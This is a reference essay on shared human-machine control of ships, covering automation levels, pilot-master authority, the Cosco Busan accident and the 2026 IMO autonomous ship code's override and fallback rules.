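# Shared human-machine control of ships, and whether an override keeps the human's judgement in play

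## Who steers, who advises and who may override

An ordinary ship's autopilot holds a heading that an officer has set. Newer navigation software combines radar, camera and position data, predicts where nearby vessels will go, and picks the ship's course and speed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, calls a ship that can to some degree operate without human interaction a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares note in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) that even in the most automated class of MASS, people still monitor the ship, usually from a remote operations centre on shore, and act as the backup when the automation fails. How useful they are in that role depends on what they can do when the software is about to make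 a move that looks wrong.

Two terms from traditional seafaring also apply to shared control. The master, commonly called the captain, is legally responsible for the whole ship. The conn is the task of directing the ship's course and speed at a given moment, and someone other than the master can hold it.

Suppose software is steering a cargo ship at night. A ferry is crossing from the starboard side, and the display shows that in two minutes the software will turn the ship 20 degrees to starboard to pass behind it. The officer on watch would rather slow down and keep the present heading, because through the window she has seen a few dim lights to starboard that look like small fishing boats, and the display shows none of them. What happens next depends on which of four arrangements the ship's designers and owner have given her.

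| The officer's position | Who chooses the action | What happens if she disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The officer; the software only proposes | The ship slows down, as she orders |
| Veto | The software, but she can stop the action | The turn does not happen, and the ship carries on as before |
| Advice | The software, with her view as one of its inputs | The plan may change or may not |
| Watching | The software | The ship turns |

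A veto gives an officer less control than it seems to. She can stop the ship from turning to avoid a ferry, but she cannot order it to slow, so after her veto the ship is still closing on the ferry. A veto is useful when it is safe to do nothing, which is often not the case at sea.

An officer who advises the software is hard to tell apart from one who only watches it, because the software chooses the turn in both cases. She is advising only if something she enters, such as a report of fishing boats on a certain bearing, could change that turn, so pressing a button that merely records her objection still counts as watching.

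To override is to take over a function from the person or machine performing it, although the IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships has its own definition. An override moves a person from one row of the table to another. A supervisor watches an automatic system and may override it, and becomes a commander by doing so. A machine can also take over a function from a human commander, which moves the person the other way.

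### Shared and traded control

Engineers also distinguish shared control, in which human and machine act on the same controls at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns and hand over between them. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, takes both ideas from the engineer Thomas Sheridan and separates several kinds of sharing. A machine may extend a person's strength, as power steering does, or reduce the person's effort, as a car does when it adjusts its own steering to stay in lane. The two may also divide a job, with the driver steering while the computer keeps the speed. Inagaki's example of trading is an airliner whose pilots usually manage both its track and its height during take-off, often hand both to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Whoever decides when each handover happens, and in which direction, holds a good part of the authority.

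Sharing can go as far as mixing the two commands. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula for cars, which in simplified symbols is

u = λh + (1 − λ)c

where h is the human's command, c is the computer's, u is what the vehicle receives, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the human has full control and at λ = 0 the computer does. The weight can stay fixed or vary, and either the driver or the system can vary it.

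On a ship, the formula works when the two rudder commands are similar but can fail when they are opposed. If the officer orders 10 degrees of starboard rudder and the software orders 14, equal weights give 12, which is unlikely to disrupt either plan. If she orders 20 degrees to port and the software orders 20 to starboard, equal weights leave the rudder amidships, and the ship heads straight for the hazard both plans would have avoided. In some designs, human and machine act on the same wheel, so the person can feel the machine's push. This warns the person of the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

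Trading has its own weak point, the handover. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing 100 studies of autonomous ships, find that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. Inagaki recounts an extreme case from aviation, the crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya in 1994. During the final approach, the pilot unintentionally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He knew the climb mode was on but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it, and he kept pushing the aircraft down to land. The autopilot's control logic treated his push as a disturbance and countered it with more force, so he pushed harder. The pilot and the autopilot were both flying the aircraft, one to land and the other to climb, and the autopilot treated none of his inputs as a judgement that might change the plan.

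### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between people and computers comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Three of the middle levels, in the shortened version that Inagaki prints, cover most of the dispute over the ship's turn.

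At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. The display proposes a turn, and the ship keeps its heading until the officer accepts. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. The display might count down from 30 seconds, and the ship turns unless she stops it. At level 7 the computer turns the ship and then informs her. If the officer is busy on the radio and doesn't respond, the ship keeps its heading at level 5 but turns at level 6. Inagaki therefore holds that the human keeps final authority only at level 5 or below.

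Even level 5 does not give the officer command, because she can only accept or refuse the proposed turn. This is a veto, except that the ship waits for her answer. To command, she must also be able to enter a manoeuvre of her own. None of the scale's ten levels describes a human adviser, whose view the computer would take into account before deciding. Some describe computers that advise people, which is probably what the scale's designers expected to build.

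A later refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gives separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The officer may have to approve every turn but still have limited control, because the software alone gathers and analyses the information she uses to decide. If she had been in a windowless room on shore with only the display, she would not have known about the fishing boats.

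The IMO's scheme, adopted in 2021, has four degrees: a ship with automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board, and a fully autonomous ship. These degrees mostly describe where people are and don't specify what happens when a person and the software disagree. Zhang and colleagues come closer to addressing this by distinguishing two kinds of remote supervisor. A backup operator follows the navigational information and decides whether to take over. A passive operator stands by until the system requests help, so their judgement is used only if the software detects that it is in difficulty.

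### Bainbridge's argument about supervisors

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to take away the skill and awareness a person needs to step in. A supervisor with an override may therefore keep the authority to take command but lose some of the ability to use it well. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

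Her argument starts with manual skill. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. This skill fades without use, and a once experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. Takeovers also tend to come when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack them.

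An operator who takes over also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once lacks that time and acts on very little information. A supervisor can't solve this by staying alert, because Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice if it fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. For example, if an autopilot holds its heading by applying a little more rudder each minute, the ship appears steady until the rudder reaches its limit.

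Finally, Bainbridge pointed out that designers install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask the person to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task", because the person cannot follow the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If a human is to check the details, she argued, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that the human can follow, even when other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace where the disagreement begins.

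The half-hour limit on vigilance is a problem for long watches on an open sea. But Bainbridge accepted manual takeover where a process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, and a ship far from traffic may allow that. She drew on other people's studies and did not run a test of her own. The experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* complicates her argument, because people understood the situation better and had a lighter workload when the computer took over the selection among options, so automating a decision does not always make the operator less aware. Bainbridge recommended a spell of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice, and she thought the most reliable systems might need the most training.

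### Two questions and one test

Either the person or the machine may hold the override. When software steers and a person may take over, the question is whether the override keeps the supervisor's judgement in play. Bainbridge's argument is the main reason to doubt that it does. When the machine may overrule the person, the question is whether the person can still be a real adviser.

There is a serious case for letting the machine overrule the human. Inagaki analysed an engine failure during an aircraft's take-off run, when the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, judge it, decide and begin to brake. They should stop below a critical speed and continue above it. His mathematical model allowed for false alarms, pilots who misread the situation, and the consequences of late or wrong decisions. He concluded that the human should have authority well below the critical speed,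 and that the computer should have it very close to that speed if the pilot may hesitate. In experiments a clearer display helped, but pilots were still less accurate than when authority shifted in this way. The result depends on how little time there is, so it may not apply to the officer in the example, who has two minutes.

Advice from a computer can make performance worse. In the experiment on levels of automation, people and computer produced worse results when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Bainbridge reports a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Neither study involved ships.

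This reference compares the cases by applying the same four-part test to each. The test is original to this reference.

1. The human knows what has control of the ship and what it is doing.
2. The human has time to judge.
3. The human has a command, or advice, that takes effect.
4. The human can reach a view independent of the machine's.

A person who lacks any one of these has no real part in the decision, whatever their job title. The pilot at Nagoya knew the mode and had a view of his own, but his command did not take effect. At level 6, the human has only the length of the countdown to judge, and experiments on takeover time (from an alert to the moment the human is in effective control) show how long people need. For an adviser, "takes effect" means that some advice she could give would change what the ship does, though not all of it has to. The officer on the bridge has an independent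 view because she can look out of a window. The test does not measure whether her view is right, so she can pass it even if the lights turn out to be buoys.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have approached the same problem through responsibility. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many states agreed that humans should keep such control, but few could define it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and the relevant facts about its surroundings, so that its behaviour would differ if those reasons or facts did. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can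 do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

A person's mere presence satisfies neither condition, because someone in the loop may still lack the information or options to influence what matters. This is consistent with the four-part test, but the two differ on whose reasons count. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the system need not track the operator's reasons, provided that it tracks those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. They hold that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules and possibly not a driver's private interpretation of them. By the same reasoning, software that refuses an officer's reckless order to cut across the ferry's bow could be under meaningful human control, even though the officer has no say. The four-part test is narrower. It concerns one person's part in one decision, so a ship can fail it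 and still be well governed.

Tracing covers what people owe one another before the ship sails, which the four-part test leaves out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose collision-avoidance system normally takes precedence in a split-second emergency, though he can override it. He has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible. They also describe how a responsibility can go unmet even when everyone involved means well. On a ship, the programmers may know that the cameras miss small boats at night and assume the officer will look out for them, while the officer may know she is answerable for the watch but believe the cameras detect everything.

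## The ship's pilot and the master

A ship's pilot is a local navigator who boards near a port or canal and guides the ship through waters the crew may never have seen. The pilot usually takes the conn, giving the helm and engine orders that the crew carries out. The master keeps command of the ship and may take the conn back. The pilot is the oldest parallel to software that steers a ship, and the master's role is that of a supervisor with an override.

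The pilot chooses each turn while the master watches, but in law the pilot is only an adviser. Maritime Mutual, a ship insurer, explains that outside Panama the pilot counts as the shipowner's employee from the moment they step aboard, acts only to assist, and never assumes command, even while giving the orders. If those orders are likely to put the ship in danger, the master has to take back the conn (direct control of the ship's movements).

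### The master's power to overrule

Regulation V/34-1 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, protects the master's judgement. Knowledge of Sea's *Master's discretion* (2024) quotes the regulation, which bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" from blocking or limiting any decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary to keep people safe at sea and to protect the marine environment. An earlier British rule, in *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, covered only decisions necessary for safe navigation.

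"Any other person" seems to include a pilot. It does not include a computer program, but a company that installed software its master could not switch off might itself be restricting the master. The 2026 code for autonomous ships has its own provisions on who the master is and what the master can do.

V/34-1 protects a master who has decided to act but gives no guidance on when to act. The more practical STCW Code, the IMO's standard for training and watchkeeping, requires an officer who doubts what the pilot is doing to ask the pilot to clarify. If the doubt remains, the officer must tell the master at once and take whatever action is necessary until the master arrives.

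Courts have been wary of encouraging masters to intervene too readily. In *The Oregon* (1895), a collision case, the US Supreme Court held that a master may advise the pilot and may displace one who is drunk or manifestly incompetent. But many errors are made by sober, capable pilots. When such a pilot misreads a mark, the master may have a minute or two to decide whether the pilot is mistaken or is relying on local knowledge.

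The most detailed guidance on how the pilot and master should work together is resolution A.960(23), the IMO's *Recommendations on training and certification and on operational procedures for maritime pilots* (2004). It starts from the principle that a pilot's presence does not relieve the master or the officer on watch of their duties for the ship's safety. They must support the pilot and make sure that someone monitors the pilot's actions at all times. These duties can conflict, since a crew that carries out every order promptly has little time to consider whether it is a good one.

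The resolution is meant to ease the conflict by having the pilot and master share a plan before the ship moves. They should agree on the passage and on what to do if it goes wrong, and discuss the weather, currents, traffic and any fault in the ship's equipment. They should keep exchanging information for as long as the pilot is aboard. Forms and checklists may support the conversation but should not replace it. The IMO also wants pilots to train in recognising the language, cultural and psychological barriers that stop people on a bridge from speaking up. These are all recommendations, and the IMO leaves pilot licensing to local authorities because each area needs its own specialised knowledge.

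### The Panama Canal

The best-known exception to the master's authority over the pilot is the Panama Canal. Article 99 of the navigation regulation in the Panama Canal Authority's *Agreement No. 360* (2019) gives the pilot control of the ship's navigation and movement. The crew remains responsible for administering the ship, good seamanship, and carrying out the pilot's orders correctly and on time. In the locks, the pilot also directs the tugs, or the locomotives that tow the ship on steel cables.

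The master or a qualified officer must still be on the bridge throughout, keep the pilot informed about how the ship handles, and see that the crew carries out the pilot's orders. Information about the ship's handling can change those orders, so the master is a real adviser. Article 99 mentions no power to take back the conn. A master convinced that an order would wreck the ship could point to the duty of good seamanship, or to SOLAS V/34-1, which contains no exception for canals. It is unclear whether either argument would succeed.

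After reports that several masters were reluctant to let trainee pilots manoeuvre their ships under a qualified pilot's supervision, the canal authority issued a reminder that its pilots have control (Maritime Professional, 2013).

The regulation gives the pilot's orders priority over the ship's automation. Some engines have a program that turns them slowly before a full start. In canal waters the engine must start within ten seconds, so the chief engineer must keep that program from activating during the transit, and the master must tell the pilot how the crew will do this.

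Boats under 20 metres normally get a transit advisor instead of a pilot. The advisor explains the procedures to the crew and leaves the steering to them. Which arrangement applies depends mainly on the vessel's size, probably because a large ship, unlike most yachts, can block the canal or damage a lock.

Liability for damage depends on who controls the ship. The Authority compensates a ship for damage in transit if its Board of Inspectors finds that the Authority or one of its employees was at fault, and it reduces the award in proportion to any fault of the ship's own people. According to the Panama Canal Authority's *Marine Accident Investigations* (2025), an owner whose ship puts to sea before the Board has finished its investigation, which includes a formal hearing, loses the right to sue the Authority. The Authority may also hold a ship that has damaged the canal until the ship posts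 a payment guarantee. Because the Board is part of the Authority, a canal pilot's own employer makes the first ruling on the pilot's mistake, although a dissatisfied owner can sue in Panama's maritime courts.

The link between control and payment goes back to the years of American administration, when the U.S. Code's *Claims for Injuries to Persons or Property* capped certain damage claims at $50,000 if no canal pilot had control of the ship. Split responsibility also gives both sides grounds for argument in court, since even a pilot with full control depends on a crew that can follow orders. In *Sociedad de Transportes Maritimos SA v Panama Canal Co*, a ship had struck first one bank of the canal and then the other. The defence claimed, among other things, that after the first impact the master and officers were in such an emotional state that the pilot had difficulty getting his orders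 understood and carried out.

The Suez Canal does the opposite. Its pilots only give advice on manoeuvring, according to Steamship Mutual, another insurer, and Gard's *Pilotage Law* adds that the master is entirely responsible there, even when the pilot makes the error. The Corinth Canal in Greece has a mixed rule. Under its *Towing & Navigation*, pilots advise and masters consider the advice, but when the ship needs a very rapid manoeuvre, the master may let the pilot give the steering orders directly, while remaining responsible for the result. Like Inagaki's proposal for aborted take-offs, this moves authority when time is short, but the master is still responsible for orders there was no time to check.

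### The *Cosco Busan*

On the morning of 7 November 2007 the *Cosco Busan*, a 901-foot container ship with a Chinese crew, left Oakland in dense fog with a San Francisco pilot giving the orders. At about 8:30 it struck the base of a tower of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. About 53,500 gallons of fuel oil ran into the bay, contaminated some 26 miles of shoreline and killed more than 2,500 birds. The clean-up cost more than $70 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage from interviews and the ship's data recorder, which captured speech on parts of the ship's bridge. It published its report as *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan with the Delta Tower* (2009). An allision is a collision with a fixed object.

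The pilot intended to pass between two towers called Delta and Echo, which stand 2,200 feet apart. He told the traffic service on shore, but the master said that the pilot did not tell him and that he did not ask. Before departure, the master and third officer had signed a checklist indicating that the pilot and master had discussed and agreed the passage plan, but the recorder picked up no such conversation.

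At about 8:22 the pilot asked the master about some red triangles on the ship's electronic chart. The triangles were the chart's simplified symbol for conical buoys, and they showed two buoys on either side of the Delta tower. The master answered, "This is on bridge." A minute later the pilot began his turn to port. He told investigators afterwards that the radar picture had become distorted during the turn, so he steered by the electronic chart and aimed for the triangles, which he believed marked the centre of the span. He was actually aiming at the tower. A radar beacon marked the true centre, and investigators found from recorded images that it was working and appeared periodically on one of the ship's radars.

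At 8:27, with the ship about a third of a nautical mile from the bridge, or two minutes away at ten knots, a traffic operator on shore noticed that it was out of position. The operator radioed that the ship was on a heading of 235 degrees and asked the pilot's intentions. That figure was actually the ship's direction of travel. Its bow pointed further to starboard, at about 262 degrees, because the ship was still sliding sideways through its turn. The pilot replied that he was steering 280, which was also wrong. He later said the call had confused him. The operator accepted his answer and did not call again.

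During that exchange the pilot pointed to the chart and asked the master whether this was the centre of the bridge, and the master said, "Yeah." At 8:29 the bosun (the senior deckhand), standing at the bow, reported in Mandarin that he could see the bridge column. The pilot saw it too and ordered the rudder hard over, but the ship's side struck the tower's protective fendering.

#### What the master saw and did not say

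The master had seen the radar beacon in the middle of the span, but the recorder picked up no comment from him about it. He did not know which span the pilot had chosen, so he could not have known from the beacon alone that the ship was heading for the wrong place. The second officer had not prepared a plan from the berth to the open sea, but the crew had drawn a course line on a paper chart on the bridge, so the ship's position could be checked against it.

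When the pilot asked about the triangles, the master thought the pilot was only curious. The master said in a later deposition that he had not realised the question was serious and "was just guessing" when he answered. He told investigators that by "the centre" he had meant the centre of the whole bridge. He also found the radio call hard to follow, because the traffic service used the pilot's personal code name, "Romeo", instead of the ship's name, and he thought it could have been a private conversation.

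The master held back partly because he did not want to make the pilot "feel uncomfortable or unwelcome" by questioning him about his plans. He understood that he had full authority, but he had never known a captain overrule a pilot. He also did not think the decision to leave in the fog was his, because the port was open and the pilot was willing to go. As the ship left the berth, a crew member remarked in Mandarin that American ships would not be under way in such conditions, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the remark reached the pilot. The Los Angeles Times' *Crew errors contributed to oil spill in San Francisco Bay* reported the investigators' view that the master's lack of experience with the bay had made him more dependent on the pilot.

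Some of this evidence calls for caution. The master testified more than a year after the accident, with immunity from prosecution, and had reason to make his answers sound casual. The pilot described an earlier conversation about the triangles, before departure, that is not on the recording. The recording does include the two most important exchanges, one about the triangles and one about the centre of the bridge.

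In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the pilot's impaired thinking due to prescription medicines, the lack of a thorough exchange between pilot and master before departure, their poor communication under way, and the master's ineffective oversight. It found that the company managing the ship contributed by failing to train the crew properly before their first voyage on it, and that the US Coast Guard contributed by failing to act adequately on medical information the pilot had given it. According to Seatrade Maritime's *Coast Guard points finger at Cosco Busan pilot*, the Coast Guard's own inquiry also blamed the pilot for an unsafe speed and the master for not knowing enough about the ship's situation to question or correct him.

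A master's override is meant to guard against the errors of an impaired pilot, and this master had about seven minutes to use it between the first question about the triangles and the bosun's warning. By the four-part test, his main failure was on the first part. He knew who had the conn but not where the pilot meant to go, so he could not tell when the ship departed from the plan. On the fourth part, he had his own radar and chart but knew too little about the bay to trust his reading of them over the pilot's. The traffic operator knew the plan and noticed the error, but could only ask about it from shore, without the master's power to overrule the pilot.

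The pilot did, however, act on the master's advice. He asked where the centre was and steered by the master's guess. The pilot relied on the master to explain the ship's chart, while the master assumed that a local pilot would already know what the symbols meant.

### Treating an automatic navigator as a pilot

There is a good case for applying the rules of pilotage to software. Seafarers already work with navigators who may know the water ahead better than they do, and several of the IMO's recommendations would carry over with little change. A pilot's licence names an area and may set a maximum size, draught or tonnage of ship, and a regulator could approve software for named waters and types of ship in the same way. The IMO recommends that authorities check every pilot's knowledge and fitness at least once every five years, and re-examine a pilot after a serious illness. Software would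 similarly need a fresh test after a fault or a major update. A pilot may refuse a dangerous ship, and software could likewise refuse to take the conn if the radar is faulty. It would also have to show its whole intended route before departure, which the pilot of the *Cosco Busan* did not do.

The comparison is much weaker once the master begins to doubt what the ship is doing. A master can ask a pilot a question that nobody planned for, and on the *Cosco Busan*, "Which span are we taking?" would probably have been enough. A pilot can also ask for help, as this one did when the chart puzzled him, which gave the master a chance that he missed. Navigation software that mistakes one object for another may not indicate any uncertainty, and its display shows only the information its designers thought to include.

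A pilot and master can share a language and still misunderstand each other. On the *Cosco Busan* they spoke English to each other but meant different things by "center", and the last warning came in Mandarin. A display can use the crew's own language, but a pilot's orders are spoken aloud, so the helmsman who turns the wheel hears each one, and so does the rest of the bridge. After the ship hit the tower, the crew reminded the pilot that the rudder was still hard to port. Software can move the rudder without a spoken order, so the crew learns of the change only by looking at a screen or feeling the ship turn.

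Pilots also have something to lose. MarineLink's *COSCO BUSAN Pilot Actions* reports that the pilot surrendered his licence shortly after the accident and that a criminal investigation was under way. The prospect of such consequences gives a pilot a reason to take a master's doubts seriously that software does not have. The financial risk is smaller than it looks, however. Under an arrangement Steamship Mutual describes, the ship's operator must indemnify the pilot unless it has bought insurance for the trip, which operators rarely do because of the cost. The operator then pays for the pilot's mistakes, much as it might pay for software errors.

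A pilot is normally aboard for a small part of a voyage, and the ship's own officers navigate the rest. Software could steer from one port to the next, and officers who seldom navigate would lose the skill they need to overrule it, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. A fault in the software could also affect every ship that runs it, rather than the single ship endangered by a pilot's misreading.

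A master working with a pilot can pass all four parts of the test, but only by learning the plan and keeping an independent check on the ship's position. With software, the master would have to do the same with less chance to ask questions. The *Cosco Busan* accident is a reason to doubt that masters will do this unprompted, since the ship's master said nothing even to a pilot standing beside him. But it is a single accident, and accident reports don't cover cases where the master corrected the pilot in time to prevent one.

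An owner who wants software to have the final say would do better to copy the Panama Canal's pilotage rules than those of an ordinary port. The canal's rules explicitly give the pilot control, and the organisation that supplies the pilot pays when the pilot is at fault. Under the usual pilotage rules, the master would be responsible for the mistakes of software that somebody else had chosen and installed.

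## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO (2026) adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code. The code makes a human master responsible for the ship whatever is steering it, which is the rule in an ordinary port but not in the Panama Canal.

The Code is voluntary for now. The IMO has invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026, and nearly all its clauses use "should" rather than "must". It covers most cargo ships that come under SOLAS, excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft, and adds to SOLAS without replacing it. A ship becomes a MASS when autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that people on board would otherwise do. A better autopilot does not make it one. The maritime authority of the country where the ship is registered (the flag state) approves each ship and certifies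 any remote operations centre that runs it.

The IMO (2026) expects to adopt a binding version of the Code by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032, after an "experience-building phase" in which governments try out the voluntary text. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group kept the target but accepted that it might have to revisit the timetable. The group also ran out of time to design the experience-building phase, so as of early October 2026 governments have no agreed way to report the results of trying the Code. The committee plans to take this up in December 2026. It will also wait until the experience-building phase to consider a Saudi proposal to write human-automation interaction into the Code.

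### What counts as an override

The Code uses "modes of operation" instead of degrees of autonomy, and these apply to functions rather than whole ships. Software might navigate on the open sea and a remote operator near port, while engineers on board look after the machinery throughout. For each mode, the ship's documents should identify which functions are autonomous or remote, who or what performs and supervises them, and where those agents are. This is more useful than a single degree for working out what part a person plays in a particular decision. Press accounts still tend to sort autonomous ships by degree. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes a range close to the IMO's four degrees of 2021.

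Clause 4.1 defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions. These actions are the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision. Software can therefore supervise other software, and the definition alone does not guarantee humans a role.

Clause 4.28 of the Code defines an override as taking over control of something that is under autonomous or remote operation. This includes an officer taking control of the ship from the software, and a master on board taking control from an operator on shore. It does not include software taking the rudder from an officer who is steering by hand on the bridge, so the Code has no name for that kind of machine override and no rule about when a designer may allow one.

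### What the person in charge must be able to do

The main clauses on human oversight are in section 8.7. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand what its systems report, verify the systems' decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override if required. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take responsibility. The ship should always have a human master with the means to intervene when necessary.

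Section 10.7 turns these into requirements for software. People should be able to check the software's performance at any time, and take over or adjust its behaviour quickly enough to keep risk and disruption low. They should also be able to give it timely "input and direction", which covers more than an emergency stop.

Under section 16.5, the override should work from any place that can control the ship's navigation, be simple to use, take effect immediately, and be independent of the system it controls. Independence matters because a stop button that sends its signal through the navigation software may fail when that software freezes. The override also needs to be simple because a person under pressure may not follow a long procedure, as happened at Nagoya.

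Section 8.7 belongs to the part of the Code that applies to every MASS, while a flag state may agree to waive chapters in the part containing section 16.5, depending on the ship's functions and intended use. A designer must therefore give someone a way to intervene, but has more room to negotiate how it works.

As written, the IMO's Code covers most of the four-part test. Remote operators should know which systems they can control and where control currently lies, and only one location may exercise control at a time. The override lets the human give a command that takes effect. "Ample time" is vaguer because the Code does not specify it in seconds or minutes. If control passes immediately, the person who receives it may not yet understand what is happening.

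The Code gives the least support to the fourth part, a view independent of the machine's. It calls for separate means of detecting and confirming a fire and, for stability, an independent function or a human operator who can detect failures in the system that monitors the ship. The chapter on navigation has no similar clause. The navigation system should make its information and analysis available, but the supervisor may have no other source to check them against.

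Under section 8.7, operators should also always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". Bainbridge argued that long spells of watching erode this ability. The Code's remedies are training, joint drills and watch duties that "maintain operational attentiveness", but it doesn't indicate how to design such duties. A flag state may also count experience in a remote operations centre as equivalent to sea service when staff there renew their certificates, so an operator could keep a certificate for years without serving aboard a ship.

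### Approving the route and choosing the turn

The master has more control over the voyage as a whole than over any one manoeuvre. Under section 16.4, the navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or change one, until the master has checked and approved it. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it addresses one of the failures on the *Cosco Busan*, where the master never learned which span the pilot had chosen.

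The Code requires no such approval for avoiding a collision. The system should assess the risk, act in good time and follow the collision regulations, and it may move the ship within preset limits on either side of the route. If circumstances require a departure from the plan, it should alert the master. The software may therefore be able to turn 20 degrees for the ferry without approval if the ship stays within those limits. Turning first and informing the officer only afterwards is level 7. The width of the limits determines how often the master's judgement is sought, and the Code leaves that width to the people who plan the voyage and design the ship.

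### Where the master must be

A master may be on board or in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if there are any "crew or persons" on the ship. A ship with a reduced crew therefore keeps its master on board, even if an operator on shore is steering.

Taken literally, this clause would forbid a crewless ship from taking rescued people aboard. Yet the Code expects such a ship to be able to shelter people recovered from the sea and let them talk to the remote operations centre. Once the first of them boards, the ship has a person aboard but no master. The drafters presumably did not mean to forbid the rescue, but the text provides no exception.

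Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, and each should have time to become familiar with the ship before taking over. The chapter on manning does not stop one master from being responsible for several ships at once, and other chapters provide for centres that operate more than one ship. The flag state may need to review its approval when a centre adds a second ship. A master responsible for five ships may have ample time to deal with a problem on one of them, but perhaps not if two need help at once.

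The company that runs the ship is supposed to consider how its safety procedures will maintain the master's overriding authority, which SOLAS V/34-1 protects on conventional ships. This is one item in a list that also includes stress and training. The IMO's committee decided that the Code did not yet need separate rules on delegating the master's tasks. It is therefore unclear how much a master on shore may hand to a remote operator while remaining responsible for the result.

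### What happens when the link fails

A master on shore can override a crewless ship only while a signal can reach it. To handle the loss of that signal, the Code defines an operational envelope, a degraded state and a fallback state. The envelope describes the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, including its area, the weather, the traffic, its communications and the division of work between people and software. The ship is in a degraded state if one system goes outside its own limits but the ship as a whole remains within the envelope. If the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined beforehand.

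Suppose software is navigating a crewless cargo ship along a coast, with the ship's master at a remote operations centre. The ship has a satellite link and a mobile-phone link, and its envelope requires at least one of them to carry radar and camera pictures to shore. The chosen fallback is to leave the shipping lane slowly and hold position in a waiting area.

| Event | State of the ship | What the master can do |
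|---|---|---|
| Both links work | Normal operation | Watch or take over |
| The satellite link fails | Degraded | Watch or take over through the mobile link |
| The mobile link also fails | Fallback; the software heads for the waiting area | Ask coastal authorities to warn other ships |
| The engine stops on the way | Beyond the fallback; a contingency plan begins | Send a tug |

In the third row the master remains responsible for the ship but has no command over it. Human judgement still has some influence, because people chose the waiting area and the master approved the voyage. But they made those choices before anyone could know what would be there that night. If fishing boats have gathered in the area, avoiding them depends on whether the software detects them.

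Under the Code, a single fault should not reduce the capacity of the connection, and the fallback should avoid harm to people and other ships. More than one independent fallback may be needed, depending on the risk assessment. The ship should also notify its operators when it enters a fallback state. If both links are down, it needs a third way to send that message, or the people on shore must infer from the silence that the fallback has begun. Some delegations that discussed the draft thought it dealt too lightly with communications and wanted an analysis of network capacity.

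A designer could also write a wider envelope that lets the ship sail without contact for an hour in open water. If a flag state accepted this, the loss of both links would leave the ship in normal operation with nobody able to intervene. That would be difficult to reconcile with the clause that gives every master the means to intervene when necessary, unless intervention does not count as "necessary" on quiet stretches of sea. Even then, nobody on shore could tell whether the stretch had stayed quiet.

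### Whether older law allows an empty bridge

The Code cannot change a treaty, and its preamble requires autonomous ships to conform to the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 94 of the convention requires each flag state to ensure that its ships are in the charge of a master and officers appropriately qualified in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering. The state must also ensure that the crew's qualifications and numbers suit the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment.

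Software does not hold qualifications in this sense, and the Code does not try to make it a master. It is less clear whether a qualified master can be somewhere other than on the ship. Article 94 does not expressly require the master to be on board, and it ties the size of the crew to the ship's equipment, so a sufficiently equipped ship might need no crew. It also directs states to follow generally accepted international regulations, which an IMO code could eventually become. But the convention's drafters assumed that masters and crews sailed with their ships, and a voluntary code a few months old is weak evidence of general acceptance.

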